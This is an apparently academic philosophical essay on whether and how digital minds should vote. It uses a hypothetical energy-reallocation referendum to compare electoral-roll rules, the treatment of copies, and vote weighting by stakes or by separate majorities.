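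Goodin's version of the all-affected principle covers minds that do not yet exist as well as those that do, because it gives a say to everyone whom any available option could affect.

In the Blog of the APA's *Democracy and Future Generations*, the philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy argues that people who aren't born yet have no rights today, but will have rights once they are born, and that this gives us duties now. The same reasoning seems to answer the objection that digital minds that don't exist yet have no interests to protect. An engineer who fits faulty cooling in January can't excuse herself by saying that the minds it damaged in March didn't exist when she did the work.

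But a duty not to harm someone requires much less than a duty to give her a vote. In *Establishing Intergenerational Boundaries*, Gillerke argues that neither the all-affected principle nor the all-subjected principle can justify votes or vetoes for future generations. He thinks they support only weaker arrangements, in which decision-makers hear arguments on future people's behalf and consider their interests.

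*Public deliberation and the inclusion of future generations* names pluralism as one obstacle to representing future people. They will disagree with one another, so nobody can speak for all of them. Digital minds could pose the opposite problem. A developer who has already chosen the preferences of 90 million minds can predict their votes far better than anyone can predict what our great-grandchildren will want. But she could have chosen other preferences, so a proxy who predicted the minds' votes perfectly would in effect give her 90 million votes.

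If the minds will be running in March, a simpler remedy would be for the territory to vote in April. Sjöstedt (2023), in *Should Democracy Become Intergenerational?*, suggests that democracy owes each generation a turn at governing, but not necessarily a part in other generations' turns. Two people can share a car in the same way, by driving it on different days. He thinks a representative can speak for people who will reach voting age in our lifetime, because they can later approve or reject what she did in their name. People whose lives won't overlap with ours can't do that, and he thinks we owe them only the conditions for governing themselves.

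If only humans vote in January, the proposal fails by 7 million to 3 million. If the minds can vote once they are running, a second referendum in April passes it by 93 million to 7 million. The January vote would then delay the reallocation by only about a month, because the minds don't start running until March. The January vote would do more harm if the humans used it to sell the power abroad on a fifty-year contract or to bar digital minds from all future elections, because the minds couldn't undo either decision in April.

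Approval after the fact is weaker evidence from digital minds than from people, though. A developer could build minds that would approve of anything.

### Whether today's laws can bind later minds

Under the all-subjected principle, expected minds have a claim to vote in January only if January's decision binds them. Some theorists doubt that any generation can bind a later one. Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, quotes Ludvig Beckman's 2013 argument that only people alive in the future can enforce a law then. If they dislike a law they have inherited, they can change it, and if they leave it alone, they presumably want to keep it.

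Gosseries tests whether we can rule people who will live after us by comparing generations with countries. French criminal law covers some acts that French citizens commit abroad, and France can enforce it when the offender comes home or by seizing property she has left there. But a future person who breaks a law we made can't travel back in time to be punished, and today's police won't be alive to pursue her. Gosseries imagines an Armenian law requiring special commemorations of the genocide in 2115 and 2215, which the Armenians of 2114 could repeal. He concludes that we leave rules to people we will never overlap with but don't rule them.

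Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, also distinguishes imposing a burden on someone from governing them. A generation that burns all the oil leaves the next one poorer without telling it to do anything. Governing requires authority that people actually accept, and Beckman thinks present people are unlikely ever to have such authority over future people.

One reply is that the dead can rule through intermediaries. A judge who strikes down a statute because an eighteenth-century constitution forbids it is carrying out instructions from people who died long ago. In *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, Andrić (2020) describes, for a different purpose, a country called Lazyland that passes a law adopting whatever traffic rules its neighbour Bureaucracia has. Bureaucracia's decisions then bind the Lazylanders, but he thinks this gives them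 no right to vote there, since they chose the arrangement and can end it. A later generation is in much the same position if it keeps an old law because the law suits it, but not if it would need a two-thirds majority to repeal the law.

Gosseries's argument also depends on law enforcers dying, which software need not do. A legislature could put the grid under the control of a program that follows its instructions for centuries and ignores any later ones. People living under that program after the legislators died would still be subject to them in a fairly literal sense.

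None of this makes much difference to minds expected to start in March, because January's legislators and police will still be there. The territory's laws will bind these minds from the moment they start running, so from then on they will have the same claim to vote as existing minds. Their claim to vote in January is weaker. Someone who turns 18 the day after an election has to obey the new parliament's laws, but few people think this makes the election illegitimate, since she can vote in the next one.

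The comparison holds only if there is a later vote. Beckman (2023), in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, distinguishes taking part in decisions about policy and law from having the power to determine the rules that structure politics. An energy decision that the minds can reverse in April makes them run slowly for about a month. An amendment that permanently keeps them off the electoral roll also takes away their power over the rules, and passing it in February instead of April doesn't make it more legitimate.

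Rose (2016) argues in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations* that the demand for future generations' full self-determination contradicts itself, because earlier people always affect later ones. He recommends an attitude he calls "reflective paternalism". His argument against full self-determination is even stronger for digital minds, because their makers choose their first preferences as well as their surroundings.

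### Minds that never get a turn

Taking turns gives a vote only to those who exist long enough to get a turn. Andrić discusses tourists who are in a country on election day. They have to obey its laws and could be punished for breaking them, so the all-subjected principle seems to give them a vote, which most people find absurd. He points out that this difficulty isn't unique to the principle, because the country's decisions also affect tourists. There is also some reason to give a vote to everyone a state governs, even briefly.

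Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour erasing outdated digital minds and replacing them with newer ones that produce more on the same hardware. This could produce enormous numbers of minds that are mature from the start and could live for a very long time, but that run only briefly because nobody pays to keep them going. If 90 million minds were running at any one time and each ran for a week, about 4.7 billion would come and go in the first year, and most of them would be erased without an election having taken place while they were running.

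If someone starts a mind on Monday and erases it on Sunday, its interest in not being erased is about as serious as an interest can be. Unlike a tourist who can't vote abroad, it has no government at home, and it will probably be gone before the next election. Such minds will be represented only if someone speaks for them in advance.

### The non-identity problem

The case for expected minds assumes that the same minds will exist whichever way the vote goes. This is almost never true of human beings over long periods. Kahane explains in *Climate Change and Non Identity* that even a tiny change to the process leading to a person's conception would have produced someone else instead. Any large policy affects who meets whom and when they have children. Derek Parfit thought we could assume that, after three centuries, nobody living in a community would have been born if it had chosen a different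 policy.

Suppose a government dumps nuclear waste cheaply, and 300 years later people near the dump have shorter lives that are still worth living. If the government had paid for safe storage, different people would be living there. The policy seems to wrong the people near the dump, but it doesn't make them worse off, because they wouldn't exist without it. This is the non-identity problem. In 2008 the political theorist Clare Heyward asked what this problem means for deliberative democrats who want to include future people in public deliberation because present decisions affect them.

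In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, Tännsjö defends the all-affected principle against the objection that it demands the impossible, since our decisions affect future people, who cannot take part in them. Tännsjö denies that we affect future people, at least beyond the next few generations.

Tännsjö calls people "necessary", relative to a decision, if they will exist whichever way it goes. We can affect them, but he thinks hardly any remain a couple of generations after a major political decision. Other people will exist because of what we decide. Their only alternative was not existing, so the decision didn't make them worse off. The remaining people are merely possible, meaning they would have existed if we had decided otherwise. Since they never will exist, he finds it hard to believe that we do anything to them.

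He allows for odd exceptions. Someone who hides a tin of poisoned food could kill a person who finds it generations later. But he thinks such cases matter little for politics.

An audience member suggested to Tännsjö that future people, whoever they turn out to be, will all want not to live beside leaking waste. González-Ricoy mentions a related reply, which gives rights to future persons as a type (human beings in general) rather than to particular individuals. Tännsjö answers that each person near the dump, if her life is worth living, has reason to be glad that the government dumped the waste. It is hard to see how these people could share an interest that none of them has individually. Tännsjö still believes the dumping is wrong, but he doesn't think it wrongs anyone.

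That is a strong reply to the claim that the waste made these people worse off, but it does not answer the all-subjected principle, because a law can bind someone who owes her existence to it. If a legislature could somehow rule people 300 years from now, those people could object to having had no say, even though they would never have been born under any other law.

Tännsjö also considers the suggestion that, if we can't include everyone a decision affects, we should include as many of them as we can. He thinks this could be worse than including none of them, because it biases the decision towards those included. If expected minds count as affected, his point counts against holding a humans-only vote in January and calling it the best available approximation.

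### A mind whose design is fixed in advance

Tännsjö was writing about humans, and a digital mind's origin can be much less accidental. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in December and stores the file. A vote in January decides only how much power the model will get, and the same file starts running in March whatever the result. By any ordinary standard, it is the same mind in both cases. That makes it what Tännsjö calls a necessary person, and he agrees that we can affect necessary people. If the vote leaves it running only one day in ten, the other result would have been better for it.

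So his argument fails for minds like this one, but it works if the design is still open on polling day. A developer who expects a power shortage might train a smaller model. Even if she sticks to her plan, training that begins after the vote could use the same data in a different order and produce a somewhat different model, much as a different sperm cell would have produced a different child. It is unclear how different the model must be to count as a different mind. The practical test would be whether the developer had fixed the design before the vote, which an official could check.

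Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running again. If it is the same person, some minds whose existence seems to depend on the decision already exist. A proposal to start 85 million exact copies of running minds would then give existing people much more life without creating anyone new.

If each copy is a separate person, the operator's policy for scheduling minds during a shortage determines how many of them are expected and how many are conditional, and she could change that policy the day before the vote. She could run all 90 million minds one day in ten, or use the same energy to run 9 million continuously and never start the rest. Under the first plan, all 90 million will exist whatever the result, but under the second, 81 million of them will exist only if the proposal passes.

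### A result that creates its own supporters

Suppose first that, in the conditional version, the 90 million minds would have good lives and be glad of them. If the proposal passes, the territory will contain 100 million beings, 93 million of whom will approve of the result. If it fails, the territory will contain only the 10 million humans, 7 million of whom will approve. Either way, a large majority of the resulting population will approve of the outcome.

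Now suppose that the 90 million new minds would be miserable and would object to having been created, but that 7 million humans want to create them for the work they would do, while 3 million are against it. Only 7 million out of 100 million would approve if the proposal passes, and only 3 million out of 10 million if it fails, so neither result would have majority support in the population that lives with it.

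| Lives of the new minds | If the proposal passes | If the proposal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 93% approve of the result | 70% approve of the result |
| Miserable | 7% approve of the result | 30% approve of the result |

The numbers are invented, but Tännsjö describes a close precedent. A government must choose between policy A, under which ten billion people will live very happy lives, and policy B, under which eleven billion other people will live lives barely worth living. If representatives speak for whoever will exist, they approve of A if the government picks A and of B if it picks B. The government could then choose either policy, which Tännsjö thinks is the wrong answer. His case has no counterpart to the miserable version, which is more troubling because nothing the government does there can satisfy its electorate.

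### Four ways to draw up the electoral roll

Four rules for deciding which minds count might help. In each case a proxy would vote for the minds that aren't running yet.

| Who counts | Expected minds | Conditional minds, good lives | Conditional minds, miserable lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who exist now | Fails, 3 million to 7 million | Fails, 3 million to 7 million | Passes, 7 million to 3 million |
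| Those who exist under every option | Passes, 93 million to 7 million | Fails, 3 million to 7 million | Passes, 7 million to 3 million |
| Those who will in fact exist | Passes, 93 million to 7 million | Either result endorses itself | Neither result endorses itself |
| All who might exist | Passes, 93 million to 7 million | Passes, 93 million to 7 million | Fails, 7 million to 93 million |

The great advantage of counting only those who exist now is that an official can find them. But this rule excludes expected minds, however soon they will start. Humans who wanted to win could hold the vote the day before anyone switched on the servers. The rule also lets 7 million humans create 90 million miserable minds without any vote on those minds' behalf.

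Counting only those who will exist under every option fixes the problem with expected minds, but it leaves the miserable minds unprotected and is easy to manipulate. Suppose 90 million minds are conditional, so the proposal is heading for defeat. If a company signs a binding contract for their hardware and a minimal power supply a week before the vote, they become expected minds, and the proposal passes by 93 million to 7 million. An opponent could reverse this by adding "cancel the contract" to the ballot, because the minds would then no longer exist under every option. A cut-off date would help, but the choice of date could decide the result.

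Tännsjö mentions that governments can now end the human race through nuclear war. If that option counts, no future human exists under every option either. Anyone who uses this rule needs to decide which options are serious, and humans and developers will disagree about that.

The problem with counting those who will in fact exist is that nobody knows who they are until the decision has been made. With conditional minds, the rule implies either that whatever voters do will turn out right or that whatever they do will turn out wrong. Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, attacks a similar view in ethics, moral actualism, which holds that the rightness of an action depends only on its effects on actual people. One of his objections is that an action nobody performs could then have a different moral status from the one it would have had if someone had performed it. For example, creating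 the miserable minds is clearly wrong if somebody does it, but under the rule there is nothing wrong with the plan if nobody does, because no actual being suffers from it.

Counting every mind that might exist gives a definite answer in every case and blocks the creation of miserable lives, but the number of minds that someone could create has no obvious limit. *Mistakes with nonexistent people* sensibly suggests counting only the minds that would exist under at least one of the available options.

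Even so, the rule lets the people who write a proposal supply their own majority. Suppose 3 million humans want a new stadium and 7 million don't. The 3 million could add a clause to create 4,000,001 digital minds that love stadiums, and under this rule they would win by one vote. If their opponents then added 5 million minds that hate stadiums to a rival proposal, the two sides would be competing to promise the most new supporters.

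Tännsjö considers representing all possible people. In his example, ten billion people would live very happy lives under policy A, and eleven billion would live lives barely worth living under policy B. The eleven billion outvote the ten billion, which he thinks is even worse than letting the government do as it likes. He then tries weighting each person's vote by what they have at stake, compared with not existing. If a very happy life is worth 10 units and a life barely worth living is worth 1, policy A wins by 100 billion to 11 billion. But policy B would win if it led to 101 billion people living lives barely worth living. Parfit called the conclusion that such a population would be better "repugnant". Tännsjö accepts it because he is a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being, but he recognises that many people don't.

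Weighting votes by stakes would also make things worse for the territory's humans, because a conditional mind with a good life ahead of it has its whole existence at stake, while a human opponent may stand to lose only her heating.

### Whether never existing can wrong anyone

The rule that includes every mind that might exist assumes that a mind loses something if nobody creates it. Roberts and Wasserman write in *Harming Future Persons* that few of us believe we can wrong those we never bring into existence. The usual reason is that there is nobody to be wronged. If the humans vote against creating 90 million conditional minds, no mind is disappointed, deprived or lonely as a result.

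The philosopher R. M. Hare (not Caspar Hare, who wrote *Voices from another world*) disagreed. He thought that denying existence to a merely possible person could harm them. This view is hard to apply to digital minds, because energy that could run 90 million minds of one design could instead run 90 million of another. If each possible mind has a claim to exist, the territory wrongs a vast number of them whatever it does, even if it votes yes. These claims give voters little guidance, since every choice wrongs possible minds to about the same extent.

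So conditional minds with good lives ahead of them don't seem to have a claim to vote for their own creation, but this doesn't make those lives worthless. Some of the 3 million humans who support the proposal may do so because they think a world with 90 million more happy minds is better, and they could be right. Lawlor recounts Parfit's view that the objection to some choices must appeal partly to the people who would have lived if we had chosen differently. Voters can take such possible people into account without giving them a vote.

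Tännsjö reaches a similar position about the future in general. Where decisions determine who will exist, he would treat democracy as a way of finding the right answer rather than adding up interests. He relies on Condorcet's theorem that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one. The theorem helps only if voters are aiming at the right answer and do better than chance on average. In the reallocation vote, humans have a strong interest in one answer, and many will know little about what a digital mind's life would be like. They might do worse than chance, in which case adding more of them would make the result worse.

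### A say only against creation

Most people think miserable lives are different. Roberts and Wasserman note that bringing someone into a truly awful existence can be wrong. Philosophers use the term "the asymmetry" for the combined view that we have a reason not to create a terrible life, but don't wrong a person by not creating them, even if their life would have been good.

The asymmetry suggests a fifth rule, which would count everyone who exists under every option, but count conditional minds only against their own creation, and only if their lives would be bad. The version of the proposal with expected minds would pass by 93 million to 7 million, because those minds would be counted. The version with conditional minds who would have good lives would fail by 7 million to 3 million, because those minds would not be counted. The version with miserable minds would fail by 93 million to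 7 million, because they would count against it. Most people would probably want these results, but that is also a reason for suspicion, since a rule designed to fit our reactions can't be much evidence for them.

Tännsjö's reasoning gives the suspicion some support. He says that leaving the miserable people uncreated would not have improved their situation, because they would have had no situation. If never existing can't be worse for someone than a good life, it seems it can't be better than a bad one either, so both halves of the asymmetry fail together.

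The best answer is that a complaint doesn't always need a comparison. Someone in constant pain can object to the pain without claiming that she would have been better off never existing. Tännsjö himself expects the miserable people to ask why we did this to them. If the territory creates the miserable minds, 90 million beings will have that question, and the government can avoid their complaint completely by not creating them. No one will ever exist to complain if it declines to create happy minds. This justifies treating the two cases differently, even if no one can measure how bad it is never to exist.

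But it doesn't show that votes are the right way to protect the minds. Suppose the proposal would create only 1 million miserable minds. With 7 million humans in favour, and 3 million humans and 1 million minds against, it passes by 7 million to 4 million. If it is wrong to create 90 million lives of misery, it is presumably wrong to create 1 million of them, and a human majority can't make it right. Votes protect these minds only if there are enough minds to defeat the proposal, whereas a law against creating minds whose lives would be worse than nothing would protect them however few there were.

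A developer could also cheat a vote count by building minds that suffer terribly but are content to have been created. A proxy estimating how these minds would vote would report no objections. Whoever enforced the law would therefore have to examine what the minds' lives were like, as well as what the minds would say about them.

If one in a thousand of the 90 million minds would have a terrible life, that is 90,000 terrible lives. An absolute ban that gives good lives no weight would therefore forbid creating the whole population. It would also forbid human parenthood, because every large generation of children includes some whose lives go terribly wrong. Either good lives must offset some bad ones, or the ban should cover only misery that the creators could foresee and prevent. The narrower ban is easier to apply to digital minds than to children, because a developer may be able to test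 a design before making millions of copies, repair a mind in distress, or give it a way to stop.

With such a law in place, the humans could decide by themselves whether to create minds with good lives, but not necessarily everything else about those minds in the same vote. Suppose a company offers to create the 90 million on condition that they never get to vote. The minds would have to obey laws they had no part in making. They could complain about this even though they wouldn't exist without the condition (the non-identity problem), because the complaint doesn't depend on their being worse off. A fair ballot would separate the question of whether to create the minds from the question of how the territory will govern them afterwards. Only those who will exist anyway would count on the first question. The expected minds would also count on the second, since it arises only if they are going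 to exist.

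## How votes would be counted among copies and very large numbers

Suppose all 90 million digital minds in the reallocation vote are already running, and everyone agrees they belong to the electorate. The proposal still passes with 93% of the vote only if each of them has as much voting power as a human. Belonging to an electorate doesn't guarantee equal voting power. Shareholders in the same company can have very different numbers of votes, and California's 39 million people elect as many US senators as Wyoming's 600,000.

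Shulman and Bostrom expect equal votes to give political control to digital minds, because digital minds could become an enormous supermajority. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. A human political party can't easily win an election by having its supporters raise more children, because raising them is expensive and takes 18 years, and many of them would vote for someone else. A company that copied digital minds might face none of these obstacles.

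Shulman and Bostrom illustrate what regulation might look like by imagining that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They expect that societies would soon limit reproduction, perhaps by making parents post a bond to cover each child's needs or by issuing a fixed number of permits. Rules like these let every new mind have a full vote by limiting how many minds there are. But they don't resolve the case of the 90 million, who already exist.

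### How many digital minds there might be

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates how many digital minds there could be in the coming decades. Shiller counts a system if it appears to have enough of five traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. He doesn't try to work out which systems will be conscious, so some of those he counts might have no interests at all.

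He used two methods. The first lists possible uses, such as virtual friends, secretaries and robots, and estimates how widely people will adopt each. The second projects the supply of computing power and assumes that 0.01% of it will run digital minds in the moderate scenario and 0.1% in the optimistic one, which also assumes faster growth in computing. Both scenarios measure capacity against Llama 2 7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023.

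| Year | Median, based on uses | 97.5th percentile, based on uses | Moderate scenario, based on computing | Optimistic scenario, based on computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 14 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 43 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 63 billion | 2.2 billion | 249 billion |

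More than nine billion humans will probably be alive in 2045. On the median estimate, digital minds would then make up less than a tenth of the combined population. At the 97.5th percentile of Shiller's first method, they would outnumber humans by more than six to one. On these figures, a worldwide digital supermajority by 2045 is possible but not the most likely result. A single territory could have one much sooner, because companies tend to put their servers where power is cheap.

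Shiller thinks demand will limit the number of digital minds more than computing power will. At the median, most of them are companions and assistants for consumers, and the number of consumers is limited. The very high estimates come mainly from simulated characters and AI office workers, whose numbers depend less on how many humans there are. He also warns that artificial general intelligence could upset the projections.

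All these estimates assume that people will build digital minds for the work or companionship they provide. A country that gave each digital mind a vote would create another reason to build them. Someone who wanted to win an election might pay for millions of minds that nobody wanted for work or companionship.

### What counts as one voter

The number of digital minds also depends on what we count. Shiller describes one model (a trained file), running on one cluster of chips, that provides conversation for a hundred virtual friends. He would count a hundred digital minds, one for each relationship with a user. Someone else could count by cluster or by model and get only one.

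Suppose the 90 million are all virtual friends, each with its own personality and memories of one user. Shiller estimates that a virtual friend will be active for about six hours a week, or 3.6% of the time, so on average about 3.2 million would be running at any moment. Suppose also that they all run on three models and that each cluster serves a hundred friends.

| What counts as one voter | Digital votes | For | Against | Result |
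|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 3 | 3,000,003 | 7 million | Fails |
| A cluster of chips | 900,000 | 3.9 million | 7 million | Fails |
| An instance running at a given moment | 3.2 million | 6.2 million | 7 million | Fails |
| A continuing character | 90 million | 93 million | 7 million | Passes |

Giving each model one vote seems wrong if its characters have separate lives. Two characters that run on the same model may remember and want different things, as identical twins do despite having the same genes. Giving each cluster of chips one vote is no better, since an operator could move a character to another cluster without the character noticing.

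Counting running instances gives a different total every hour, and an operator could start all 90 million at once on polling day. Weighting each mind's vote by how much of the week it runs might be fairer, but the same rule would reduce the votes of humans because they sleep. If humans counted only for their waking hours, about two thirds of the day, the proposal would pass by 5.2 million to 4.7 million. We don't reduce the votes of people who sleep a lot, and it isn't obvious why we should reduce the votes of minds that somebody else switches off.

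A continuing character is the best candidate for a vote, provided that it has interests and can deliberate, because it will live with the result and can remember what it promised. But a character can also divide. An emulation could split into a thousand copies on the morning of an election and merge them again that night. Bostrom and Shulman point out that related copies might resemble each other more closely than distant stages of one human life do, and suggest that such copies might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively. A woman of 70 has one vote even though she may disagree with most of what she believed at 20, so a thousand copies that agree about nearly everything should probably share one vote too.

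The argument is much weaker for copies that have lived apart for ten years, because they may have different friends, jobs and politics, and no plan to merge. A law could treat copies as separate voters after a fixed period apart. The length of that period would be somewhat arbitrary, as is a voting age of 18.

New copies can share a joint vote without being one mind in every respect. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, treat copies of an emulation as distinct persons, so deleting one would typically be a serious wrong. Bostrom and Shulman think running a conscious program twice produces twice as much experience. If that is right, cutting the power to a thousand copies harms a thousand minds. The case for a joint vote then has to rest on how copying affects everyone else's votes.

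### Sharing one vote among copies

If people could duplicate themselves, elections might go to whoever was able and willing to pay for the most clones. Shulman and Bostrom expect that a society facing this problem would amend its constitution, perhaps to require anyone who made copies to share her voting power with them. They argue that if such a rule would be acceptable for humans, a similar one may be acceptable for digital minds.

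Suppose the 90 million minds belong to 1,000 groups of 90,000, each made up of an original and its copies. The members of each group split the one vote that the original once held, so each gets one 90,000th of a vote. Together, the digital minds make up nine tenths of the population but have 1,000 votes, about one ten-thousandth of the total. The proposal fails with about 30% support (3,001,000 votes to 7,000,000).

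This rule removes any electoral reason to make copies. But a copy doesn't choose to be a copy, and often the original won't have chosen it either. If a company copies a mind 90,000 times to answer customers' emails, the minds lose their votes because of what the company did. We don't treat human families this way. If a couple has eight children, each gets a full vote as an adult. Shulman and Bostrom can reply that nobody has eight million children. That is a good reason to restrict mass copying, but a weaker reason to leave the copies almost voteless forever.

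The rule is also easy to avoid. A company could produce 4,000,001 minds with slightly different designs and claim that each was an original. To stop this, officials would need to decide how similar two minds must be to count as copies, but the company would probably design its minds to fall just outside the definition.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest a narrower rule, under which the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies while similar minds with a lawful origin kept their full votes. They accept that how a mind came into existence doesn't by itself change its moral status, but they think overriding practical reasons can justify treating minds of equal status differently. Such a limit could deter illegal copying, though punishing the person who made the copies would be fairer if the authorities could catch her.

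Some people might want to discount copies' votes simply because the copies will all vote the same way. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) studied voting between groups of different sizes and asked how many votes each group's delegate should have for every individual to have equal influence. If everyone's preferences are independent, the number is the square root of the group's size. Under this rule, a delegate for 90,000 copies would have 300 votes, and a human speaking only for herself would have one. The digital minds would have 300,000 votes in all, and the proposal would fail by 7 million to 3.3 million.

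But Kurz and colleagues call this result fragile. If opinion divides along group lines, the weights should soon become proportional to size. Copies that agree with each other and disagree with humans fit this description, so if each copy is a separate person, the same reasoning gives each group 90,000 votes. Agreement alone is therefore a poor reason to discount votes. Farmers mostly agree about farm subsidies, and each still has a full vote. Agreement is more worrying if somebody manufactured it.

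### Voting power in proportion to stakes

A copy with one 90,000th of a vote needs electricity as much as it would if it were the only one of its kind. The rule that Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* would take account of this by giving people power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the choice affects her interests, and feeling strongly about an issue doesn't increase it. Someone with no stake gets no vote. The rule gives people equal votes when their stakes are roughly equal, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey think is reasonable to assume in general elections.

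*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) supports a similar rule with an example about three people. Each has a proposal that matters enormously to her and very little to the other two, who mildly oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, and each person loses on the decision that matters most to her. If votes are proportional to stakes, all three pass.

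Weighted votes sound undemocratic partly because of John Stuart Mill, who wanted to give educated people extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject Mill's scheme, which ranks people by their supposed judgment. Under their rule, weights change with the decision, so someone whose vote counts heavily on energy may have almost no say over a school in another town. They argue that equal votes can be disrespectful if they let people with little to lose impose a great loss on a minority.

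To apply the rule to the reallocation vote, suppose that each digital mind gains 2 units of well-being if the proposal passes, and that each human has a stake of h units. In millions of units, the digital minds contribute 180 in favour (90 × 2). The 3 million human supporters add 3h, and the 7 million opponents have 7h. The proposal passes if

180 + 3h > 7h,

which means that h must be below 45. A human needs a stake more than 22.5 times as large as a digital mind's for the opponents to win. If h is 20, the proposal passes by 240 to 140. If h is 60, it fails by 420 to 360.

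With these numbers, both sides' interests seem to count. Digital minds outnumber the humans nine to one, but the humans would probably still win if they would otherwise freeze. They would lose if they only had to wear an extra jumper.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove that if everyone votes for whatever is best for themselves, and each vote's weight equals the voter's stake, the winning option is the one that produces more total well-being. This result can fail when people vote against their own interests. Suppose the digital minds would gain 180 million units in total, all 10 million humans would lose h units each, and the 3 million humans who support the proposal do so because they care about digital minds. The humans would lose 10h million units in total, so the proposal does more good than harm only if h is below 18. But it passes whenever h is below 45, because the vote counts the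 losses of the 3 million supporters as though they were gains. If h is 30, the proposal passes by 270 million to 210 million, even though the humans lose 300 million units and the digital minds gain only 180 million.

The theorem also covers totals that give priority to people who are badly off. Here a voter's weight is the difference between f(x) and f(y), where x and y are her levels of well-being under the two options and f is a function that rises more slowly as well-being increases. Suppose the proposal would take each human from 100 to 50 and each digital mind from 10 to 12. If votes are weighted by stakes alone, it fails by 350 to 330. If f is the square root, a human's weight is about 2.9 and a digital mind's about 0.3, and the proposal passes by roughly 36 to 21 because the digital minds start out so much worse off.

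### Who would measure the stakes

All of this depends on someone knowing h. According to Angell and Huseby, an official would need to know how many of a voter's interests the decision affects, how important those interests are to the voter, and how much the decision affects them, and would need the same information about everyone else. If the voters are human, the official can at least assume that being cold is about as bad for one healthy adult as for another.

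We may have no common scale for comparing the preferences of humans and digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom explain that the standard way of putting numbers on preferences measures how much someone wants one thing compared with another. We can multiply all of a person's numbers by a thousand without changing any choice she would make, so we can't use them to tell whether she wants heating more than a digital mind wants processing time. One remedy is to rescale everyone's numbers so that each voter has an equal say, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital thermostat might then count for as much as a complex mind.

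Pleasure and pain are also hard to compare between minds. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post for the research firm Arb Research, expresses doubt that some minds can feel more intense pleasure than others. One solution its author favours implies that the strongest pleasures and pains are equally intense in every mind that can feel them. A commenter replied that one person's worst pain might be 20 times as intense as her greatest pleasure and another person's 40 times, so no single rescaling would match both their greatest pleasures and their worst pains. The commenter thought the clearest comparisons were between identical brains. That would help an official compare one copy with another, but the reallocation vote depends on comparing copies with humans.

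Since everyone already knows how each group will vote, whoever sets h decides the result. If an honest assessor put h between 10 and 100, her estimate would not settle who should win. Both sides would also put heavy pressure on her, because moving her estimate from 44 to 46 would change the outcome.

If I were drafting a law, I would not weight individual ballots by stakes, though a cruder use of the principle may be more practical.

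Brighouse and Fleurbaey use the principle that power should be proportional to stakes to explain why a town decides local matters and a nation decides national ones. A constitution could similarly let humans decide about human hospitals and digital minds decide about server maintenance, without measuring anyone's stake. A shared power grid would remain a problem, because both groups have a large stake in it.

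Proportional voting would also give enormous power to a super-beneficiary, a being that gains far more from resources than a human does. If each human's stake, h, is 50 units, the 7 million human opponents outweigh the 3 million supporters by 200 million units. A single digital mind with more than 200 million units to gain could reverse that result.

Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed a rule in 2014 that would prevent this. Each voter gets the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. A super-beneficiary could put all its power into the energy vote, but it couldn't have more than anyone else. The rule doesn't reduce the advantage of a large group, though. If all 100 million voters put half their power into the energy vote, the proposal still gets 93%. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticises Shulman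 and Bostrom for conflating one mind that is very good at turning resources into well-being with many ordinary minds whose combined claims are large. A limit on each voter's power addresses only the first case.

Angell and Huseby reject the fixed total and keep votes proportional to stakes. They face a similar worry about rich people, who might have a stake in everything because they own property in many places. They answer that autonomy is what matters, and that it matters more for people who have little of it. A few poor people about to lose a site that is central to their way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with a large investment. The same answer would limit the votes of some super-beneficiaries. A mind that would feel extraordinary bliss if it had more power wouldn't gain much control over its life, whereas a human without heating may lose a good deal. But a mind that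 is switched off nine days out of ten has very little autonomy, so its vote would count for a lot.

### Separate majorities

The territory could also count humans and digital minds separately and pass the proposal only if a majority of each group supports it. All the digital minds vote yes, but only 30% of the humans do, so the proposal fails. For it to pass, just over 2 million of the 7 million human opponents would have to change their minds.

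One objection is that this lets 7 million voters overrule 93 million. Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that protections like this need not be undemocratic. In his view, equating democracy with majority rule conflicts with political equality, because it overlooks the power that numbers give and so can't explain the inequality that persistent minorities face. Humans could easily become such a minority in an electorate that is 90% digital.

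| How the votes count | Support for the proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 93% | Passes |
| One vote per original, shared with its copies | 30% | Fails |
| Square-root weights for groups of copies | 32% | Fails |
| By stakes, if a human's stake is 20 | 63% | Passes |
| By stakes, if a human's stake is 60 | 46% | Fails |
| Separate majorities | 100% of digital minds, 30% of humans | Fails |

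Requiring a majority of each group avoids having to measure stakes, and creating more digital minds wouldn't let them outvote the humans. But the rule favours whoever has the energy now. If digital minds already had most of it and the humans wanted some back, the digital minds could refuse. The territory could reduce this advantage by having every division of the grid expire after, say, five years. If the two groups couldn't agree on new shares, an independent arbitrator would set them, so neither group could get what it wanted just by refusing.

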